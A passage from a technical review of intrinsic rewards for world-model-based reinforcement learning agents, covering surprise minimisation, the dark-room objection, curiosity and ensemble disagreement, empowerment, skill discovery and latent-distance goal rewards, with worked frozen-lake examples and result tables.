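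An appendix to the paper qualifies these results by reporting that SMiRL agents in Doom learned to end the episode as soon as possible, since this returned them to a familiar starting state. In Tetris, they quickly stacked pieces into a single tower and lost. Berseth and colleagues therefore made the Doom player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they used "soft resets", which clear the board after a loss without ending the episode or resetting the density.

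The lake example shows why the agents had a motive to end episodes early. Log-probabilities of discrete outcomes are never positive, so further steps can lower the total reward but never raise it. With the counts above, staying on square 1 for all 15 steps gives a total reward of −11.31, while walking straight to square 6 or 8 ends the episode in three steps with a total of −7.19. The agent should therefore head for the Frisbee or the hole, which are equally good. If the episode always ran for 15 steps and the agent remained on the square it reached, the second plan would total −19.43 and the agent would stay on square 1 instead. Changing when episodes end can therefore reverse the agent's behavior, even though that rule isn't part of the reward.

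The designer can also influence a SMiRL agent in other ways. Berseth and colleagues initialised the Tetris density with a picture of a board they wanted, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. They also point out that behaviour depends heavily on which readings go into the state, since an agent cannot be surprised by a change it has no sensor for.

### A signal for being present

In the extreme case, the agent tracks a single bit. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) used the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to keep flapping to stay in the air while pipes scroll towards it. The game awards a point for each gap the bird passes through, but the agent never received these points. Instead, it received a number v, which was 1 while it was in the game and 0 otherwise, with no indication that either value was good.

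The agent keeps θ, the share of recent readings that were 1, and the surprise of a new reading is −ln θ for a 1 and −ln(1 − θ) for a 0:

| θ | Cost of "present" | Cost of "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The agent is indifferent at θ = 0.5 and prefers being present by 2.20 nats at θ = 0.9, although only the record has changed. Ovalle and Lucas compared a model-free agent that only minimises this surprise with one that plans by expected free energy. The planner uses a learned world model and an evolutionary search over action sequences. It uses the positions of the bird and the pipes to help predict v, but its learned preference concerns v alone.

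In its first, unskilled attempts, the bird survived for roughly 19 to 62 steps. Ovalle and Lucas call this period essential because it fills the record with ones. If each attempt adds a single 0 at the end, even an attempt of 19 steps gives θ = 0.95. On average over 10 runs, as the planning agent improved during training, its readings became more uniform and its preference for being present grew stronger.

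This works better than the separate counts for each time step, which produced agents that sought out holes on the lake, because in Flappy Bird the agent records dozens of ones for each zero. But the formula treats ones and zeros symmetrically. If the bird had crashed immediately and the agent had gone on recording zeros, θ would have fallen below 0.5 and the agent would have come to prefer being absent. Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge that their model assumes an agent can measure its own integrity, and that nobody has a principled way to say what such a signal should contain. The designer made a large contribution by choosing v and choosing to track nothing else.

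### The self-prior

Kim and colleagues fit a density to everything an agent senses over a long period and use it as a prior preference, which they call the self-prior. They divide observations into two groups. Extrinsic observations, such as blood sugar or battery charge, have to stay within limits for the agent to survive, so their preferred distribution is fixed. Intrinsic observations, such as the pattern of touch on an arm, can vary harmlessly, and for these the agent learns the distribution. If the two groups are independent, the preferred distribution is a product:

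P*(o) = P*(fixed part) × P*(learned part)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the planning score has separate terms for fixed needs and familiarity, plus the usual term for information gain. This is the main advance on Pepper, which did not represent fixed needs explicitly. Kim and colleagues left the fixed term out of their experiments to isolate the effect of the learned one, so they have not yet shown how an agent behaves when the two conflict.

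The test case is an infant that notices a sticker on its arm. In the simpler version, the agent's right hand is at one of five positions, 0 to 4. The left arm has touch sensors at positions 1, 2 and 3, each on or off, which gives 5 × 8 = 40 possible observations. The hand can stay, move left or move right, and the agent compares all 81 plans of four moves. Its world model is complete and accurate from the start, so information gain doesn't affect which plan it chooses.

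The self-prior starts out flat, and at this stage the agent ignores a sticker. The agent then moves its hand at random for 10,000 steps with no sticker, and learns that a touch occurs only where its hand is. When the experimenters put a sticker on position 1 while the hand is at position 4, the agent feels a touch far from its hand, which it has never felt before. It moves its hand to position 1, where the sticker and the hand activate the same sensor, so the sensation is familiar again. When the experimenters move the sticker to position 3, the agent follows it.

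To estimate the size of this effect, suppose all 40 observations start with a count of one and the hand spends equal time at each position. A familiar observation then has a count of 2,001 and the strange observation a count of 1, a difference of ln 2,001, or 7.6 nats per step. The experimenters then left the sticker at position 3 for 20,000 more random steps. This raises the count for the hand resting on the sticker to 6,001 and the count for the hand at position 4 with a touch at position 3 to 4,001, so the difference shrinks to 0.4 nats. In the experiment, the agent no longer reached consistently for a sticker at position 3, though it still reached for one at position 1.

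The second version has continuous readings. The simulated arm has a grid of 80 by 30 touch sensors, and the agent controls its right shoulder, its right elbow and the height of its hand. The sticker comes off if the hand stays on it for 10 consecutive steps. The agent learned a world model much like Dreamer's and used a neural density model as its self-prior. After 2,000 episodes, it reached for a new sticker and kept touching it until it came off. Expected free energy fell when the hand reached the sticker and was lowest once the sticker had gone. The density model had to combine touch with the hand's position to produce this behavior, because a sticker and a resting hand each cause one point of contact.

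The evidence from this version is weaker than the description suggests. Kim and colleagues report the course of expected free energy across 64 runs (8 trained models in 8 environments), not how often the agent removed the sticker, and they chose the run they illustrate because it showed reaching clearly. They also controlled what the agent would find familiar. Half of the episodes the agent collected included a sticker, but they selected the self-prior's training data so that only about 5% did, because the density model ignores the order of events and could not follow a gradual change. The agent's model still determines the reward values, as their definition of an intrinsic reward requires, but whoever selects the model's training data strongly influences them. If most of the episodes used to train the self-prior had included a sticker, the same agent would have had much less reason to reach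 for it.

### The dark-room objection

It seems that an agent that wants familiar sensations could easily get them by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection to the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. According to the principle, all living things act to avoid surprise.

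Thornton, the information theorist, describes a dilemma that arises because surprise depends on a model. If the theory allows an animal to have any model, it is true by definition, because every behaviour is unsurprising under some model. If the theory instead uses the plain frequencies of raw sensations, it is no longer true by definition, but it predicts that animals will look for the least stimulating place available.

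Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. H(s) is the entropy of the sensations themselves, and it is zero in a room where nothing varies. H(s|m) is their average surprise under the animal's model m. If an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1%, every moment in the dark carries 4.61 nats of surprise, however uniform the darkness is, so the animal will leave. Cave-dwelling species stay because they have evolved a model that gives caves a high probability. Friston accepts that this is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

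Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that the animal would leave the room under this reply, but doubt that the reply explains anything. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger in them, then people dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. They also reject the suggestion that hunger would drive the animal out, since a starving animal can predict its growing hunger. Finally, they point out that an agent can remove a mismatch by changing its prediction, which is often easier than acting to fulfil it. A thirsty person who predicts that she is drinking can fetch water, or she can stop predicting it.

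The charge of triviality is less serious for machines, because a designer can read the density before the test and use it to predict what the agent will do. That prediction can be wrong, as it would have been if Kim and colleagues' agent had not reached for the sticker. The point about revising predictions is more damaging, because density-based agents revise theirs constantly. Suppose an agent has recorded 90 light readings and 10 dark ones. Its first moment in the dark has a surprisal of 2.30 nats. If something keeps it there for 80 readings, the two counts are equal, and after that it prefers the dark. A SMiRL agent can come to prefer the dark sooner, because it starts each episode with no expectation of light. The sticker that stopped being interesting after 20,000 steps is a small example of the same process, and so is Pepper's preference for grey walls.

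Friston's reply therefore protects an agent only as far as its expectations resist new evidence. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark make the same point in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), their answer to Sun and Firestone. They say that some predictions about the body's needs are innate and have high precision, so the agent holds on to them, and that others gain precision through repetition. This resembles Kim and colleagues' division into fixed and learned terms. Evolution gives animals their fixed predictions, but somebody has to write them down for a machine, so the part of the machine's reward that keeps it out of the dark room is not self-supervised. In another reply, Klein raises the more general concern that a theory can fit all the behaviour without explaining how motivation works.

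Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) instead argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises expected free energy over the long term also seeks information, so curiosity leads it out of the room. This works only while the agent has something left to learn, and in the discrete sticker experiment it had nothing to learn from the start. The argument also depends on choosing expected free energy as the objective, as three of the four writers, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, have pointed out.

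### Environments that supply their own surprises

Berseth and colleagues avoid the problem by using SMiRL only in unstable environments, where disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, for example, the pieces keep falling, so the agent has no dark room to retreat to and must act to keep its observations predictable. They agree that SMiRL may find a trivial solution in a static environment.

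They check for instability by comparing the entropy of the states that three agents visit: one that acts at random, one that seeks novelty, and SMiRL. A selection of their results, averaged over three runs, shows the contrast. (Entropies of continuous readings can be negative.)

| Game | Random | Novelty-seeking | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
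| Berzerk (Atari) | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid (Atari) | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

Tetris and Doom are already about as disorderly as a novelty-seeking agent can make them, and SMiRL can remove a lot of that disorder. It can remove very little in Berzerk, and in River Raid it ended up with more entropy than random play. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expect the method to do poorly on most Atari games.

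This is a fair but limited reply to the dark-room objection. The comparison requires a trained SMiRL agent, so it can confirm that the method suited an environment only after training. Instability can also be temporary. The shelter and the safe room in HauntedHouse are both dark rooms, because once the agent is inside, it has no reason to do anything else. It counts as successful because the designers wanted it to reach them.

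### Switching between avoiding and seeking surprise

Avoiding surprise suits some environments and seeking it suits others, so an agent could try to find out which kind it is in. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses before each episode whether its reward will be log p(s) or −log p(s). Earlier agents alternated between the two on a fixed schedule. This one uses a bandit algorithm, which tries both, keeps a running average of how well each has worked, and increasingly picks the better one.

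The bandit needs a payoff that doesn't come from the task. Hugessen and colleagues let a random agent play first and measure the entropy of the states it visits. After each episode the payoff is

f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

If the random agent has an entropy of 100, and avoiding surprise lowers entropy to 90 while seeking surprise raises it to 150, the payoffs are 0.1 and 0.5, and the agent will settle on seeking surprise. The reasoning is that random actions cannot control anything, so an entropy much higher or lower than the random agent's is a sign of control.

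In a static maze, the agent that only avoided surprise stood still, an example of the dark-room problem. The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise and found the goal. In Tetris it learned to avoid surprise and consistently survived the 200-step episodes. A third environment contained butterflies that moved at random until the agent caught them. On a large map of 32 × 32 squares, the adaptive agent chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies, since catching them made the environment more predictable. These results are averages over five runs.

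Results on standard games were mixed. In simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, the agent scored about as well as one trained on the real score. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, the states visited by an agent trained on the score have about the same entropy as those visited by a random agent, so controlling entropy does little to teach an agent how to play.

The butterflies also reveal a flaw in the payoff. On a small map of 10 × 10 squares, even the random agent caught most of them, and avoiding and seeking surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount. The adaptive agent settled on seeking surprise, so it avoided the butterflies. Hugessen and colleagues then varied the number of butterflies on the large map. With very many, random play again caught a lot of them, and the adaptive agent learned to leave them alone. At intermediate densities it kept switching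 between the two objectives, and with very few it caught nearly all of them. Although the task was always to catch butterflies, the agent's choice of objective depended on how well random play did, because the payoff measures how much the agent changes its world, not whether anybody wanted the change. On the frozen lake, switching to surprise-seeking would get the agent off square 1 but give it no reason to prefer the Frisbee to the hole.

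## Rewarding new knowledge and control over outcomes

An agent that seeks surprise looks for rare observations, whether or not it can learn anything from them. Curiosity rewards are instead high where the world model still predicts badly, and most are meant to fall as the model improves. Empowerment rewards are high where different actions reliably lead to different outcomes.

### Prediction error as curiosity

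The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's mistakes. The agent predicts what will follow an action, takes the action, and receives the squared distance between the forecast and the result:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

Here f(s, a) is the forecast and s′ is the actual outcome. The agent then trains the model on the same transition, so a repeated event earns less reward each time and the agent turns to other events. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards of this kind in 1991. A widely used modern version is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Deepak Pathak and three co-authors published in 2017.

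*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) applies such a reward to a simulated agent in a 10 by 10 metre room with up to two objects. A second network, the self-model, predicted how wrong the world model would be after each possible action, and the agent favoured actions for which the predicted error was large. The agent first learned how its own movements changed what it saw. It then paid more attention to the objects, which were harder to predict, and eventually gathered them together, although it was never rewarded for touching anything.

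### The noisy television

Some events stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. Suppose a screen on square 3 of the frozen lake shows a 0 or a 1 with equal chance at every step. The best forecast is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25. If the lake never changes, the agent can learn to predict everything else with zero error. An agent that maximises prediction error will then walk to square 3 in two moves and stay there by pushing against the edge for the other 13 steps of every episode. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

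An agent can also get trapped by outcomes that aren't random, if its model can't learn to predict them. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. Physics determines where each key ends up, but the model can't learn to predict it, so the robot may keep playing with the keys forever. Haber and colleagues describe a similar trap for a model that has to work out which action the agent took. If the agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays still whatever the force, so the model can't infer the force from its observations.

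ICM partly defends against noise by measuring prediction error only in the features of an encoder trained to identify the agent's action from two successive observations. Static on a screen does not help identify the action, so training does not push the encoder to represent it. The defence fails when the agent causes the noise itself. If the agent has a remote control and each press brings up a random channel, the picture depends on its actions, and the prediction error stays high.

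Another option is to reward learning progress, the drop in prediction error over time. The agent then gets no reward for watching the random screen once its error has settled at 0.25. Pathak and colleagues agree that this solves the problem in principle, but point out that researchers had demonstrated it only with a few input variables and that it is hard to scale to images.

### Information gain and disagreement between models

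Information gain separates what the model could still learn from what no model could predict. If θ stands for the parameters of the world model and o′ for the next observation, the expected gain is

I(o′; θ) = H(o′) − H(o′ | θ)

The first entropy is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the correct parameters. The gain is the difference between them, which is the parameter term of the expected free energy, used on its own. For the screen on square 3, both entropies are 1 bit once the agent has learned that the two digits are equally likely, so the gain is zero.

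A large neural network has too many parameters for an exact calculation. Pathak and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of five models, each with different starting weights and its own random resample of the agent's data. The reward is the variance between their predictions:

| Predictions of the five models | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 0.2, 1.0, 1.6, 0.5, 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.348 |

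Both rows have the same average forecast, but the reward is 87 times as high in the second. The models were probably trained on little data there, so they should learn something from a visit.

The screen's noise distracts the agent only temporarily, because disagreement should fade as all five models learn the same average. If each model averages its resample of n recorded digits, the variance between their predictions is roughly 0.25/n. This variance falls to 0.025 after 10 observations and 0.0025 after 100, while the prediction error remains near 0.25.

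The reward has to use the variance of the models' predictions rather than of their errors, because models that disagree can have equal errors. If the right answer is 1.0 and two models predict 0.5 and 1.5, both are off by 0.5. Pathak and colleagues tested a reward based on the variance of errors, and it did significantly worse. Their own method explored ordinary Atari games about as well as the best earlier methods or slightly better, and they report that it did not get stuck in environments with random dynamics. However, the models can agree and all be wrong, because networks of the same design may make the same wrong prediction about a place none of them has seen. The agent then has no reason to go there.

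### Planning towards disagreement

An agent can compute prediction error only after it has seen the result, but it can compute disagreement before it acts, because the formula doesn't contain s′. A planner can therefore look for states that the models haven't learned about yet. *Plan2Explore* (2020) contrasts this with exploration methods that have no world model. Those methods reinforce behaviour that led to something new in the past, even though what it led to may no longer be new.

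Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced Plan2Explore, which combines disagreement with an early version of Dreamer. Starting from a few random episodes, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It trains the world model on all the images and actions it has recorded.
2. It trains five small networks to predict the encoder's 1,024 features for the next image, given a latent state and an action.
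3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined sequences, with the variance between the five predictions as the reward.
4. It runs that policy in the real environment and adds the results to its record.

Sekar and colleagues also explain why variance can stand in for information gain. They treat each network's prediction as a bell curve of fixed width, which makes H(o′ | θ) a constant. To maximise the gain, the agent then only has to maximise the entropy of the five curves combined, which is greatest when their centres are far apart. That entropy has no convenient formula, so they use the variance of the centres. (They divide by 4 where Pathak and colleagues divide by 5, which would turn 0.004 and 0.348 into 0.005 and 0.435. The ratio is the same.)

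After exploration, the researchers give the agent a reward function for a task. The agent labels its recorded experience with this reward, learns to predict it, and trains a new policy in imagination. Before the researchers measure its score, the agent gets no further experience in the "zero-shot" test and 150,000 environment steps of practice in the "few-shot" test. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that must balance, swing, walk or run. The maximum score is about 1,000.

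| Agent | Zero-shot, mean of 20 tasks | Few-shot, mean of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error, same world model | 489 | 538 |
| Disagreement, looking one step ahead | not run on all 20 | 259 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, trained on each task's reward | 695 | 700 |

The large gap between Plan2Explore and the one-step version suggests that looking further ahead helps a lot. The difference between disagreement and prediction error is smaller. Sekar and colleagues say that Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer, which is reasonable for the few-shot results (92% of Dreamer's mean) but generous for the zero-shot ones (81%). Among the agents that explored without a task reward, Plan2Explore had the best zero-shot score on 10 of the 20 tasks, prediction error on 6 and random actions on 4. On one task, making a four-legged body walk, Plan2Explore scored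 183 and Dreamer scored 921. Each result is an average of only three runs.

The clearest benefit of rewarding new knowledge is that the resulting world model can be reused for different tasks. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its experience to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as well as ones trained on data from random exploration. Plan2Explore collected its data without a task reward, and its world model could be used to train policies for all four tasks.

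### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

When an agent does well with one intrinsic reward, the rest of the agent's design could be responsible. To control for this, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 intrinsic rewards in the same DreamerV3 framework. Nine reward curiosity, four reward visits to rarely seen states, and eleven reward control or distinguishable skills. Each intrinsic reward affects the world model only through the experience the agent collects. Separate networks learn the tasks, and task rewards can't change the model during exploration. The paper also tests three ways of training the model's latent states, one of which reconstructs the observations.

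The first experiments tested zero-shot control on 25 Control Suite tasks, after the agent had explored for a million steps using readings from the body's joints instead of images. With many of the rewards, it scored as high as an agent trained on the task. In Craftax, a Minecraft-like game that the agent saw as images, it explored for five million steps, and the best result was 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall.

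Disagreement was not clearly better than plain prediction error. Keller and colleagues measured how much exploration improved later learning, as a percentage of the task-trained score. Averaged over nine settings, the gain was 19.8% for disagreement, 17.7% for prediction error, and 18.0% and 10.7% for two more elaborate estimates of information gain. In Craftax, prediction error did particularly well at zero-shot control. None of these experiments adds a noisy television, so they don't test the argument about noise. The results suggest that an engineer who expects little noise can start with prediction error, the simpler reward.

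The best reward for learning Craftax was Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares a state with other recent states. The other comes from random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights. The imitation is poor for unfamiliar states, and RND uses the size of the error as its reward. After 500,000 steps of task practice, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9. Starting from scratch, an agent would have needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, so Keller and colleagues report that exploration reduced task practice by a factor of 6.22, not counting the five million steps of exploration. For a single task, starting from scratch would have used less experience in total, so the method is useful if several tasks share the exploration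 or if experience with a task reward is hard to obtain.

Training the task policy for longer inside the frozen world model could also backfire. In Craftax, up to 50,000 updates improved zero-shot play but made the agent worse at learning from new experience afterwards. At 500,000 updates, zero-shot play stopped improving and later learning suffered badly. Keller and colleagues suggest that the world model represents familiar situations well but those needed for further progress poorly, so a heavily trained policy becomes too fixed on behavior that suits the familiar ones.

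### Curiosity behind the wheel

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) applied the same idea to driving in CARLA, a traffic simulator. The agent is based on DreamerV3, and eight small networks predict its next latent code. It drove for 500,000 steps in one town, with the networks' disagreement as its only reward. Khanzada and Kwon then froze the agent and tested it on four fixed routes, both in that town and in one it had never seen. Finally, they trained it for 10,000 steps with a hand-written reward for lane following or collision avoidance, keeping the world model frozen.

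These are the average success rates in the unfamiliar town, in per cent:

| Training before the task | Frozen exploration policy | Lane following | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 73.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| RND | 55.8 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| ICM prediction error | 48.6 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| None; 510,000 steps on the task reward | not applicable | 89.0 | 88.4 |

The rules for ending an episode help to explain why an agent rewarded only for disagreement among its models completes nearly three quarters of its drives safely. Even during exploration, an episode ended when the car hit something, left the road, drove in the wrong direction or crossed a lane marking. The agent's reward is a variance, which is never negative, so every further step can add to its total, and an agent that crashes loses whatever it might still have earned. (SMiRL's log-probabilities instead gave its agents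 a motive to end episodes early.) The agent therefore had a reason to obey traffic rules that the designers had written into the simulation, although no task reward covered them.

This also complicates the comparison in the first column. As written, Khanzada and Kwon's formulas subtract a running average from the ICM and RND rewards but not from the disagreement reward. An agent whose rewards average zero loses nothing on average when an episode ends. Part of disagreement's advantage may therefore come from a stronger motive to keep driving rather than from better exploration.

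Khanzada and Kwon present the results as controlled evidence about how a change of town affects the agent. The agent saw images in which the simulator had already labelled roads and vehicles, and it had no brake. It also received no route instructions, so a success shows that it could drive a fixed course but doesn't show whether it could navigate to a destination.

### A reward that runs out

Once an agent rewarded for disagreement has nothing left to learn, it has no reason to do anything, like the lake agent without preferences. Sekar and colleagues expect their five networks to converge on identical predictions when the agent has explored its whole environment. A frozen lake that never changes has only 24 combinations of square and move to learn, with four moves from each of the six squares where an episode can continue. After the agent has tried them all often enough, every plan has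 a reward of about zero, including the one that leads to the Frisbee.

In a larger world this could take a very long time, but the reward would still shift from place to place. A place is attractive only until the agent understands it, so the rewards at one moment are a poor guide to what the agent will pursue later. This suits a reward meant for building a model, but it also means that somebody has to give Plan2Explore a task afterwards. Rybkin and colleagues suggest that people could do this with a demonstration, a description of the desired end state or an instruction in plain language, all of which come from outside the agent.

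### Empowerment

A reward for control can persist after the agent has learned everything. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its future state:

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the actions. In information theory, this quantity is the capacity of a channel, the most bits that a sender can transmit in one use. Here the agent sends a message by choosing an action and reads it in the resulting state. Empowerment is high when many outcomes are available (a large first entropy) and the choice of action settles which one occurs (a small second entropy).

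Moves on the lake always work as intended, so the second entropy is zero, and one-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares that one move can lead to:

| Square | Where one move can lead | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (centre) | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 bits |
| 2 (edge) | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 bits |
| 1 (corner) | 1, 2, 4 | 1.58 bits |
| Hole | nowhere else | 0 bits |
| Goal | nowhere else | 0 bits |

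In the corner, "left" and "up" both leave the agent where it is. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it must move right, move down and stay put a third of the time each. If it chose each of the four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time, and its actions would carry only 1.5 bits.

The centre is no better than square 2 when the agent looks one move ahead, but it is better when the agent looks two moves ahead. Two moves from the centre can end on eight different squares, which gives 3 bits, compared with 2.81 bits from square 2 and 2.58 from square 1. The designer therefore affects what the agent prefers by choosing how far ahead it looks.

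An agent rewarded for empowerment gains nothing from noise. If the ice were so slippery that every move led to a random neighbour, the agent's choice would not affect the outcome. The two entropies would then be equal, so empowerment would be zero however varied the outcomes were.

The hole and the goal, where the Frisbee is, are both worth 0 bits because the episode ends there and the agent can do nothing more. An agent with this reward would avoid both squares. It could go to square 2 and push against the edge for the rest of the episode, earning 2 bits per step. If the simulation continued after the agent picked up the Frisbee, the goal would be worth 2 bits, like any other edge square. Empowerment gives the agent a lasting preference for having more options, but not for reaching the Frisbee.

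### Learning distinguishable skills

Exact empowerment is impractical when states are images and plans are long. Skill discovery replaces single actions with whole patterns of behaviour and learns them. In DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need"), by Benjamin Eysenbach and three co-authors, the agent draws a random skill number z at the start of an episode and its policy can see that number. A classifier, q, tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The reward is

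r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that number. With four equally likely skills on the lake, the agent earns ln 4, or 1.39 nats, whenever the classifier is certain and right. This equals the 2 bits of the centre square. If two skills lead to the same square, the classifier can only give each a probability of one half, and the reward drops to 0.69. The policy and the classifier learn together, so the skills gradually move apart.

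They need not move far. A classifier can tell neighbouring squares apart as easily as distant ones, so four skills that settle on squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 earn the full reward without ever approaching the Frisbee. A robot could similarly learn 50 slightly different ways of standing. METRA and its close relative CSF instead make the skill z a direction and reward movement along it:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

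φ is a learned map from states to points. METRA also limits how far apart φ can place two successive states, so the agent can accumulate a large reward only by reaching states that are many steps away.

Keller and colleagues included DIAYN, CSF and several estimates of empowerment among their 24 rewards. The family did reasonably well when the agent could read its joints directly. With images, its world models supported new walking tasks much less well than those built by curiosity, and in Craftax many of its members were no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that the networks that estimate the information between skills and outcomes cope badly with so many inputs. In a ranking from 0 to 100 across six settings, the four best curiosity rewards averaged 83 and the four best rewards for control or skills averaged 53. (The researchers chose these sets using the same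 results, so the figures describe this experiment and may not carry over to others.)

The test was somewhat unfavourable to skill discovery because it measured how useful the collected data were for training a world model, and the networks that learned the tasks could not use the discovered skills. Keller and colleagues note that an agent could plan with skills if its world model took them as inputs, and that this might help with long tasks. Several of the rewards were simplified versions of the published methods. One of the empowerment estimates leaves out the maximisation over actions that defines a channel capacity.

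### Curiosity and control on dangerous ground

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in grid worlds with hazards. The main grid world has lava, which ends the episode, and slippery ice, on which the agent can't control where it goes. The agent starts in a corner and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. The paper measured novelty as how surprising a state was, given how often the agent had visited it.

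The first agent kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Over 10,000 steps, rewarding information gain produced the most thorough exploration but also frequent deaths. The agent's interest in the ice should in principle fade, as it does for the noisy screen, but learning how the ice behaves takes many visits, and on each one the agent may slide into the lava. The agent updates its table so quickly that a single visit teaches it nearly everything about a predictable square. With empowerment alone, the agent never left its starting position and never died. Rewarding the sum of the two produced the best ratio of discoveries to deaths.

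The second agent was DreamerV3, which had to learn its own latent states from images. Empowerment now led it to explore the whole starting room, but it still did not pass the gap. Adding information gain helped less than it had before.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer in four simpler kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random, and tested it on new layouts with an ordinary task reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable worlds, and empowerment worked better in random ones. Combining information gain and empowerment generally worked at least as well as using either alone. The Dreamer agent with the novelty reward explored least, because its latent codes kept changing slightly during training, so familiar places kept looking new. With empowerment, the agent in a predictable world settled into what the researchers call a "comfort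 zone", away from walls and lava, while in a random world it had to keep moving to retain control.

Information gain failed in the random, harmless world, where the agent fixated on walls that moved unpredictably and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that in practice information gain often fails to distinguish what an agent can learn from what it can't. For the Dreamer agent, the formula explains much of this failure, because it measures how much a new image changes the model's estimate of the current latent state. If a wall can appear in one of two places with equal chance, each new image shows where it is and earns the agent 0.69 nats, however well the model has learned the odds. The agent learns where the wall is now, but nothing about how walls behave. Ensemble disagreement doesn't count information about the current state, so this result is not evidence that it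 has the same flaw.

The case for combining curiosity and control also depends on how large the two rewards are. On the frozen lake, the agent would learn which arrangement it is in the first time it visited square 8, which is worth 1 bit. The visit would also end the episode, so the agent would lose about 2 bits of empowerment for each of the 12 remaining steps. An agent that added the two rewards would stay on safe ice and never find out where the Frisbee was.

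## Rewarding progress towards a goal inside the model

Rewards for curiosity and control give an agent no reason to prefer the Frisbee to the hole. A person can give it a reason by showing it a picture of itself on the Frisbee's square. The agent can then compute its own reward by measuring how close each imagined outcome comes to the picture, so nobody has to score its attempts.

### Latent distance as a reward

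The encoder turns the goal picture into a latent state z*. For each candidate action sequence, the dynamics model predicts the latent state ẑ in which the sequence would end. The reward is the squared straight-line distance between the two, with the sign reversed:

r = −‖ẑ − z*‖²

If each latent state had only two numbers and the goal were (1, 2), a plan ending at (1, 1) would earn a reward of −1 and a plan ending at (4, −2) would earn −25.

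Apart from a constant, this is the log-probability of a state under a normal distribution centred on z*, with a variance of ½ in every direction. The goal picture therefore replaces the hand-written log-preferences of 4 and −4, and it also ranks all the states in between.

An encoder trained only to make the next latent state easy to predict could map every image to the same point. The predictions would be perfect, but all distances would be zero, so the planner would have no basis for choosing actions. LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Lucas Maes and four co-authors published in 2026, avoids this with a second training term that pushes the latent states towards a standard normal distribution. LeWM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of world model that predicts encoded images instead of pixels. It learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards.

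### Fast LeWorldModel

Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, keep LeWM's reward and change how the model predicts. Their agent plans as follows:

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image as 192 numbers each.
2. It samples 300 sequences of five actions. Each action lasts five time steps, so a sequence covers 25.
3. It predicts where each sequence ends and computes the squared distance to the goal.
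4. It keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest distances, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats.
5. It carries out the resulting plan, then plans again from a new image.

LeWM predicts the effect of one action at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors accumulate. Fast LeWorldModel predicts the results of the first action, the first two, the first three and so on, directly from the current state and in parallel.

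Gao and Xu tested both models on four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 98 | 88 | 96 | 80 | 90.5 |
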